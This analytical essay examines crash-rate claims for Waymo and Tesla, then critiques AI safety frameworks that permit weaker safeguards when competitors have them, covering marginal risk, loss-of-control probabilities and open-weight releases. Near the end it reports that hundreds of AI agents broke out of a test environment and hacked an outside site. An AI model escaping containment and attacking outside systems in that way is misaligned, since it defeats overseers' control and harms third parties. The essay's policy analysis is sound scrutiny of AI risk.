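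The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost identical to Waymo's own.

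The results for all police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The analysis included only 64 driverless Waymo crashes in total, so the Austin figure is weak evidence. The San Francisco figure is more informative because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, so its cars seem to be much better at avoiding injuries than at avoiding minor damage.

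Empty cars could exaggerate the benefit, because a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 52% of driverless crashes, across all operators, involved a car without passengers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones, but in 44% of those where the car had a passenger. Raising Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion would still leave it 72% below the benchmark. Crashes that open an airbag also show the same 82% reduction, and airbags open whether or not anyone is on board.

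Limiting the comparison to newer human-driven cars makes even less difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re led together with Waymo. The study found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than for recent models with modern safety features.

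None of this evidence applies to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found that Waymo crashed less often than a benchmark of human Uber drivers, while its rival Cruise crashed significantly more often.

### Deaths and freeways

Even 271 million miles is too few to compare fatal crash rates. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) cites a calculation that 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatal crash rate was no worse than the national average. At 25 miles an hour, that is about 274 million miles.

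Average drivers would have about three fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as average would have one or none about 20% of the time by chance. Waymo therefore combines fatal and serious-injury crashes, of which it had about 3 against an expected 58. This is strong evidence that its vehicles have fewer severe crashes overall and a good reason to expect fewer deaths, although a system could avoid most severe crashes and still handle some rare, deadly situation badly.

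The overall average also combines very different results for different types of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. Jang found that driverless cars were rear-ended about eight times for every time they rear-ended another vehicle, whereas the ratio for human drivers is one to one. Driverless cars might bear some responsibility for being hit if they brake unusually sharply, but Jang saw no sign of this in the data.

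The average excludes freeway driving. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) adds that cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the fixes Waymo made after similar incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

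Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its crash rate even if the benchmark had covered freeways. But every car that enters a closure endangers the road workers inside it, and cars running the same software can all make the same mistake.

The DMV's order shows why a regulator needs to look at particular failures as well as averages. It doesn't contradict the 82% figure, which Waymo limits to surface streets.

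### What Tesla compares

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's figures therefore measure the software and an attentive driver together, on roads where the driver chose to turn the software on.

The main problem with Tesla's early safety reports was that they didn't account for the type of road. In the quarterly figures, which Tesla began publishing in 2018, cars using Autopilot had on average a 43% lower crash rate than Teslas that people drove without Autopilot but with features such as automatic emergency braking. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on fast roads, mostly freeways, compared with 30% of the miles driven without it. Goodall found that drivers in a large national study crashed about twice as often per mile off the freeway as on it.

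These numbers are enough to work out how much of Autopilot's advantage came from the roads. Set the freeway crash rate at 1 and the rate on other roads at 2.01. Even if Autopilot made no difference, the crash rates would be:

- with Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
- without it: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The roads alone would make the crash rate for Autopilot miles 37% lower. When Goodall adjusted for this, the 43% advantage fell to 10%. Adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would raise the company's reported crash rates by a further 11% in any comparison with the general public.

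In January 2023 Tesla changed the comparison by merging its two categories of driving without Autopilot, with and without active safety features, and revised its past figures. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, found that the merged crash rate was close to the old rate for cars without those features. For the first quarter of 2020, Autopilot's advantage was 51% over cars with active safety features before the revision, and 66% over the merged category afterwards. The merged rate would make sense only if Teslas had driven about six times as far without the features as with them, which is hard to believe because automatic emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive. Goodall could not determine the cause, but suggests that some crashes or miles may be missing.

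### "Ten times safer"

The claim that FSD is ten times safer depended on two different definitions of a crash. Tesla counted crashes in its own cars only if they set off an airbag or similar restraint, but its figure for the average American driver included crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, which are often milder. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* describes a Reuters investigation in which Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan used airbag crashes for both groups and found that the advantage fell from ten times to about three.

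Tesla defends the towing data as the closest official match to the major collisions it tracks, though the same federal data included a separate count of airbag crashes. It also says that the most direct comparison is between its own cars with FSD on and off. That is a better comparison, and it gives a much smaller number. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, takes these highway figures from Tesla's November 2025 report:

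| Highway driving | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage over it |
|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle, by Tesla's estimate | 1.5 million | 5.9 times |
| Tesla with active safety features, FSD off | 5 million | 1.8 times |
| Tesla with FSD on | 8.9 million | |

The average American car is 12.8 years old and the average Tesla 4.1, so newer safety equipment explains some of the gap between the first two rows. But age is unlikely to explain all of a threefold difference, because recent models in the insurance study of Waymo had only about 15% to 20% fewer claims than all vehicles. Much of the rest probably comes from comparing airbag crashes with towing crashes.

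Even the 1.8 may be too high. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD ten seconds before a crash, Tesla counts it as a crash with FSD off, which lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the rate it is compared with. Koopman also points out that a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla.

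Tesla has since produced a better comparison for European regulators. Its *Article 39* filing separates North American data by road type and reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Separating the data this way addresses the problem that accounted for most of Autopilot's apparent advantage. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers turn FSD off in heavy rain, for example, those harder miles count as manual driving, which makes FSD look safer by comparison. Some benefit seems plausible to me on this evidence, but I would not put a number on it.

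Tesla's critics can also compare different kinds of crashes. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of 229,000 miles between minor collisions for the average driver. Robotaxi operators have to report many minor contacts that ordinary drivers never report. IIHS judged only 22% of such reports from 2021 to 2024 serious enough to be reported to the police. The robotaxis may well be worse than human drivers, but the fourfold gap doesn't establish this because the two figures count different kinds of crashes.

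### California's case over the names

In November 2023 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had also advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. In December the DMV adopted the judge's conclusion that the names were misleading and broke state law, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

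The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and it then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla kept both licences.

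Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, alleging that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*).

The ruling resembles the ban on "light" cigarettes, because a product's name can mislead people even if no advertisement makes a false statistical claim. But the DMV ruled on what the names implied the cars could do and did not address Tesla's crash statistics, so Tesla can still tell Californians that FSD is many times safer than the average driver.

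### Drivers who stop paying attention

A misleading name or statistic is more dangerous when a system needs supervision. Tesla drivers who trust Full Self-Driving too much may not notice when it fails. Too much trust can do little harm in a Waymo, because nobody expects the passenger to intervene.

A small drop in a driver's vigilance can outweigh a large improvement in the software, as in the earlier example of the complacent human reviewer. If a driver who used to prevent 99% of the software's crashes now prevents only 95%, the share that still happens rises from 1% to 5%. The car is then safer than before only if the software alone would crash less than a fifth as often.

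IIHS says that supervising partial automation is monotonous enough to wear down people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In a June 2026 letter, two US senators warned NHTSA that misleading statistics could make drivers rely too heavily on FSD (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Electrek thinks FSD has improved a great deal and worries that this improvement is making drivers complacent.

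Tesla argues that its drivers remain attentive. Of 513 million lane changes made with FSD, only 2.5% came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver from its monitoring system. That is still about 13 million lane changes, and the figure excludes inattention the system did not detect. Koopman thinks the monitoring is too permissive. Tesla also reports 67% fewer signs of fatigue with FSD on highways than in manual driving, and found that over 90% of drivers in its European tests checked a mirror, window or screen before the car changed lanes. Those drivers were in Tesla's engineering vehicles, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary owners behave.

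Whether partial automation reduces crashes is still disputed. According to Koopman, IIHS has concluded that systems like FSD are convenience features, not safety features. Tesla's filing suggests that the software does reduce crashes, but its data cannot separate the software's effect from the conditions in which people use it. The 10% reduction Goodall found for Autopilot is small enough that weather or traffic could account for it. Automatic emergency braking, which leaves the driver fully in charge, has a clearer benefit. Waymo says it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car rear-ends the one in front.

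### Could extra travel cancel the benefit?

With an 82% lower crash rate, Waymo's cars could drive 5.6 times as far as the human drivers they replace before injury crashes increased. To reach that point, total traffic would have to grow by more than 450% if Waymo replaced every human driver, but by less than 5% if it replaced 1% of human driving. Waymo says the break-even is an 80% increase in all driving, but it has confused the size of the cut in the crash rate with the growth in driving needed to cancel it.

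Waymo's effect on total injury crashes depends on what share of its miles replace human driving. The rest come from people who would have taken a bus or train, walked, or stayed at home. Even if those alternatives had no crash risk, Waymo would reduce injury crashes as long as more than 18% of its miles replaced human driving.

Empty running makes the test harder. A private car doesn't drive across town to collect its owner, so if half of a taxi's miles are empty, it drives two miles for each one it replaces. Half is a rough guess, taken from the share of driverless crashes without passengers. Human-driven taxis also run empty, so the last column applies only to trips that replace private cars:

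| Measure | Cut per mile | Travel that cancels it | Passenger miles that must replace human driving | The same, if half of all miles are empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | 68% | 3.1 times | 32% | 64% |
| Injury crashes (Waymo) | 82% | 5.6 times | 18% | 36% |
| Serious injuries and deaths (Waymo) | 95% | 19 times | 5% | 10% |

Waymo would probably pass the test for injuries. It describes its service as comparable to human ride-hailing, and many of its customers would presumably have taken an Uber or driven otherwise. However, its safety data do not show how riders would have travelled without it. Waymo cites studies in which shared autonomous vehicles greatly reduce traffic, but those describe what could happen if people shared vehicles, not what Waymo's customers do.

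Whether Waymo's rides replace car trips matters more as the service grows. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, after about 171 million in all previous years. At its average rate, it would have about 67 injury crashes over 100 million miles. If human drivers would otherwise have covered the same distance, they would have had about 377. If nobody would have made those trips by car, the 67 are mostly additional. A survey asking riders how they would have travelled without Waymo would considerably narrow the range between these two cases.

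The safety benefit of driver assistance can be canceled by a much smaller increase in travel than that of driverless taxis. If Autopilot reduces crashes per mile by 10%, an 11% increase in driving cancels the benefit, and some owners could plausibly drive that much more because commuting is less tiring. Tesla reports crashes per mile, which doesn't show whether owners are driving more.

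## Safety frameworks that allow weaker safeguards when rivals have them

Waymo and Tesla compare crash rates to show that their products are safe. Some AI companies also use comparisons in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set the safeguards each capability requires. These frameworks allow weaker safeguards if a competitor's similar model has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

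Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them referred to competitors' models in this way, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allowed in 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In April 2025 the company added a section on marginal risk. It applies when another developer has a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

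- rigorously confirms that the situation has occurred
- judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version of May 2025, normally let the company deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were well short of a danger threshold or the required safeguards were in place. It made an exception if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly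 in making the case for US regulation.

Anthropic's clause was looser than OpenAI's in two ways. It could apply before the competitor had crossed the threshold, and it did not require Anthropic to stay safer than that competitor. OpenAI's promise to stay safer prevents two companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. If a rival's safeguards rate 3 out of 10 and OpenAI's rate 8, OpenAI could go down to 4, but that would give the rival no reason to go below 3. The least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

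OpenAI and Anthropic both started with stricter policies. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause allowing weaker safeguards when rivals have them. Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. OpenAI added its clause six months later, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism.

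### Comparisons built into the definition of danger

Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework said that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The September version removed that sentence but still allowed weaker security for a model if its capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

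The other three companies used the comparison earlier, when deciding whether a model was dangerous at all. Microsoft considered what a model added beyond existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon considered what a model added beyond published research and existing tools such as internet search.

Meta's 2025 test was the most permissive. A model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, the attack could still happen with only one of them available, so on a literal reading neither model is critical. Meta did not explain how it applied the test, so the test may have been stricter in practice.

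Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable for failing to protect the worker. An AI company that recognised a risk, added safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor might also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

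### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In early December, its website listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as the current version.

Anthropic's previous policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, apart from the exception for competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. For example, if a model could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, the policy recommends that the developer present a strong argument that the model will not make such teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even if they steal it. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong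 as its current ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

The stated reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The 2025 clause applied only after a competitor acted, whereas the 2026 policy relaxed Anthropic's commitments in advance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

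The new version also makes it harder to use a competitor as a quiet excuse. Anthropic has to publish regular risk reports that assess the absolute risk remaining after safeguards, and to admit when that risk is significant even if its own marginal contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must also publish:

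- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Usually the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must also approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review from the centre where Williams works, points out that the reports also let Anthropic signal concern about the risk from the whole industry.

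An appendix to Anthropic's safety framework uses comparisons with competitors to raise standards. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, also delaying if necessary. The first commitment doesn't apply if a competitor may soon have such a model, and the second doesn't apply if even one competitor that has one can't make the argument.

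These commitments may soon matter. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It is less clear whether this makes any existing model "highly capable".

OpenAI has added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI says it will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework, including where its own practices go beyond the law.

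### Has any company used such a clause?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly invoked its clause. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment and does not seem to have announced one. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk and rated each low or very low. It based its decision to continue on those ratings, so it did not need to argue that other developers were just as dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, the August report covered both absolute and marginal risk and also rated the risks low.

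Companies could still be making smaller comparisons without announcing them. Under the Microsoft and Amazon frameworks, a competitor's model could affect whether a new model counts as dangerous. If the comparison kept the new model from counting as dangerous, the company would not need to lower any safeguards, and outsiders would not see it use an exception.

### Would attackers simply use the other model?

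The companies' argument is easiest to accept for deliberate misuse. If another equally capable model will help an attacker, refusing to help may only send the attacker to that model. Strict safeguards also cost money, delay releases and block some legitimate requests, and a company could reasonably object to these drawbacks if they bring no gain in safety.

How much misuse a company's safeguards prevent depends on how many attackers would succeed with a competitor's model instead. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse the company's model, and its safeguards stop all of them. If 99% then succeed with the competitor's model, the safeguards still prevent 10 cases of misuse. If only 70% do, the safeguards prevent 300.

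Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level:

- **Awareness.** Attackers know that the competitor's model can help them. They may not, especially if nobody has published its dangerous capabilities, and may simply try the best-known model.
- **Easy switching.** Attackers can move to the other model with little trouble. This is often true of two chatbots, but running an open-weight model can take computing power and technical skill.
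- **No benefit from combining models.** Using both gives attackers nothing extra. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because two models can have different strengths.

The third condition can fail even if every attacker already uses the competitor's model. That model might be better at planning and the developer's model better at writing code, so weakening the safeguards on the developer's model would still help those attackers.

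The companies are right that a competitor's weak safeguards reduce the benefit of strict ones. For some kinds of misuse, the remaining benefit may be too small to justify strict safeguards. Showing this would require evidence about what attackers know and do, and none of the six frameworks explains how the company would get that evidence.

### How would a company know?

Before lowering its safeguards, a company has to establish that a competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold and lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

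Companies find the first of these hard even for their own models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable with its own.

Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. Competitors keep some of them secret, and different methods can work equally well. A company can also be wrong about its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted about eleven months. According to Mowshowitz, the gap affected roughly 50,000 people who were giving feedback on the company's models.

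Anthropic missed this gap in its February 2026 risk report and later raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. It thinks the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it also concluded that similar problems were more likely to exist. Anthropic overlooked the gap in its own systems for most of a year, so a competitor would have had little chance of assessing those systems correctly.

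Companies' mistakes about their rivals are also likely to favour weaker safeguards. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to overestimate a competitor's capabilities and underestimate the competitor's protections, since both errors make its own safeguards look less useful. Joint testing would help reduce these errors, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models. OpenAI's clause at least requires rigorous confirmation, but the company has not said what would count as rigorous.

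### Accidents and loss of control

A company can't use the switching argument for accidents. Someone who receives dangerous health advice was not looking for the least safe model, and would not necessarily have gone to a competitor and received the same bad answer. The number of accidents depends on how many people use each model.

Suppose a careful company has ten times as many users as its careless competitor:

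| | Users | Serious failures per million users a year | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless competitor | 50 million | 10 | 500 |
| Careful company, strict safeguards | 500 million | 2 | 1,000 |
| Careful company, weaker safeguards | 500 million | 8 | 4,000 |

If the careful company weakens its safeguards, total failures rise from 1,500 to 4,500 a year. These numbers are invented, but a company can triple the harm in this way and still be safer than its competitor. OpenAI's clause would forbid this because the overall risk rises meaningfully. The clause's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer would not be enough by itself to prevent it.

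For loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it, Williams and colleagues consider a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second model with the same, independent chance nearly doubles the total:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

Safeguards on a second model make a large difference to total risk even when the first model has none. If strict safeguards would cut the second model's risk to 0.1%, the total would be about 1.1%. Dropping them because the first company has none would raise the total to 1.99%, an increase of about four-fifths.

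The figure holds only if the two risks are independent. The second model adds less risk if both models would fail for the same reason at the same time. It could add more if escaped models exchanged code or reinforced each other's harmful behaviour.

A very dangerous competitor can make added risk look trivial. If the first model had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding a second with a 1% chance would raise the total to 50.5%. A company might call this increase small because it is only 1% in relative terms, but it adds half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe.

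### How small increases accumulate

Anthropic does not define "small" numerically, nor does OpenAI define "meaningfully". If companies treated any increase of 5% or less as acceptable, ten successive 5% increases would raise total risk by 63%, as in the earlier example of successive releases. If the risk started at 1%, the first increase would add 0.05 percentage points and the tenth about 0.08, so no step would look much worse than the one before. After 15 steps, the risk would have more than doubled.

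One company could take all ten steps with successive models, or ten companies could take one each. With several companies, each can truthfully say its own contribution was small, and there may be nobody responsible for adding up the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

If several companies' frameworks allow weaker safeguards when a rival has them, one company that weakens its safeguards could give all the others a reason to weaken theirs at about the same time.

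A small increase in a very large risk can be worth a lot of money to prevent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. Raising that chance by 5%, from 1% to 1.05%, would then add roughly $10 billion or more a year to expected damages.

Anthropic has adopted two useful checks. For one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, it measures the risk a model adds relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't move when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. In its February risk report, the company also asked how high the risk would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. A company that asks this can't excuse its contribution to the risk on the grounds that it is, say, only one of ten developers.

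### Open-weight models

The debate about open-weight models made marginal risk a common term in AI policy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Critics worried that open models would help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Defenders replied that much of the same help was already available elsewhere.

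In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to test such claims. An analyst should first specify the threat, then establish what risk and defences would exist without open models. The analyst should then gather evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, assess how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that most existing research had not done enough of this to establish the marginal risk.

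Comparing models with existing tools was a useful correction in 2024, when some studies showed that a model could provide dangerous information but didn't check whether a search engine could too. But a lack of evidence for added risk doesn't show that the added risk is low, and findings about the models of that time are weak evidence about much more capable ones.

OpenAI used a similar comparison when it released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before the release, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. This version did not reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also found that existing open models came close to matching this version on most biology tests, and concluded that the release would not substantially advance what open models could do.

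That argument was stronger than one about a competitor's closed model. OpenAI could download the other open models and test them directly, and it did not have to guess at hidden safeguards because attackers could remove most safeguards. It also tested both the version it planned to publish and the version an attacker might create.

Judging a model only against other open models would be risky because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of models could each add a little risk and together add a great deal. OpenAI's "High" threshold limits this buildup because it does not rise when competitors publish more capable models.

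### The European rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, allows two kinds of comparison with other models.

A developer does not have to meet the Code's commitment on security against theft for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

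The other provision lets a developer skip some of the usual checks, including some independent evaluations, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant capability tests, and the developer must not foresee new kinds of risk or know of differences that would increase risk.

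A careless competitor's model would be a poor reference model under this rule, because the developer would have to treat its risks as acceptable. Anthropic's 2025 clause, by contrast, applied when a competitor posed a serious risk to the world. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, so the most natural choice is its own earlier model or another it can examine fully.

The provision still allows small differences to accumulate if a developer keeps replacing the reference model with its latest release. The limit on capability scores makes this less likely, because most new models are more capable than their predecessors. Williams and colleagues think the Code leaves it unclear whether companies may use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures, as opposed to weaker security.

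### When absolute risk cannot be measured

Companies often can't measure absolute risk, which is a good reason to use marginal risk despite these problems. Mowshowitz reports the ranges Anthropic used in August 2026 to estimate the danger from new biological weapons. Anthropic put the chance that a given group would try to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade.

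Multiplying these ranges together gives a risk per group of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500, a 400-fold range, and Mowshowitz thinks some of the inputs are far too low. If a safety framework required a precise figure for total risk, nobody could provide one.

A developer can measure some differences much better. It can give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on a relevant task. Anthropic's August report cites a study of 2025 models that found an uplift of 1.42 times. Such a result can show whether a new model helps more than an old one and where safeguards would do the most good.

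But a company can't judge from the uplift alone whether the resulting risk is acceptable. If the chance of an attack rose by the same factor, it could go from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 350, or from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 140,000, depending on the starting risk. Those two cases might justify very different safeguards. A company that doesn't know which case it faces can't know that a small relative increase is harmless.

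The measurement argument is strongest when a developer can test the comparison directly, such as against an older model, a downloadable model or no AI at all. It gives much less support to clauses about closed competitors, because their safeguards are among the hardest things for another company to measure.

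## The argument that a more careful developer should build first

Some AI companies compare themselves, as well as their products, with a worse alternative. They argue that somebody will build powerful AI soon, so it is better to have companies that take safety seriously in the lead than only less careful ones. This argument uses careless rivals to justify building a model at all, whereas safety frameworks use them to justify weaker safeguards on it.

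OpenAI's founders made an early version of this argument in 2015, when they wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

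Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, sets out a more detailed case in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argues that some dangers may appear only in near-human-level systems and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a safety lab that stayed far behind the leaders could study neither. Anthropic also admits that safety-motivated research might speed up dangerous technology, and calls the choice a balancing act.

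The argument rests on four premises:

- Others would build the technology anyway.
- The new company is safer than they are, and stays safer under competition.
- Its arrival does not speed up the race.
- It can influence its rivals and the rules.

The premises can partly make up for one another. A company that sped up the race a little could still lower total risk if it persuaded everyone else to be much more careful.

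### Would others build it anyway?

If any single company stopped building AI, others would almost certainly continue. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several Chinese developers would carry on. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

The premise is much weaker for the leading companies as a group, because each is one of the "others" that the rest cite. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that agree a slowdown may be necessary, though none thinks it can slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build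 the tools for a slowdown. People who sign such a statement don't think the race is inevitable, although an agreement among American companies would not cover China.

The argument that someone will build the technology anyway also ignores when they will build it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. A company that brings those levels forward by a year therefore does harm, even if somebody else would have reached them eventually.

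Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or dangerous agents from the weak models of the time. If he is right, speeding up AI development did little harm before 2023 but has done more harm since then, a period in which Anthropic has been selling its own models.

### Is the new company safer?

Some evidence supports Anthropic's argument. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to outsiders only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

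Jacob Coxon, a prominent critic of Anthropic, resigned from his job as a researcher there in September 2026. He had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Benton (2026) similarly argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Benton thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had no incident as severe. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic has also dropped a pledge to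 halt development if it could not control the risks.

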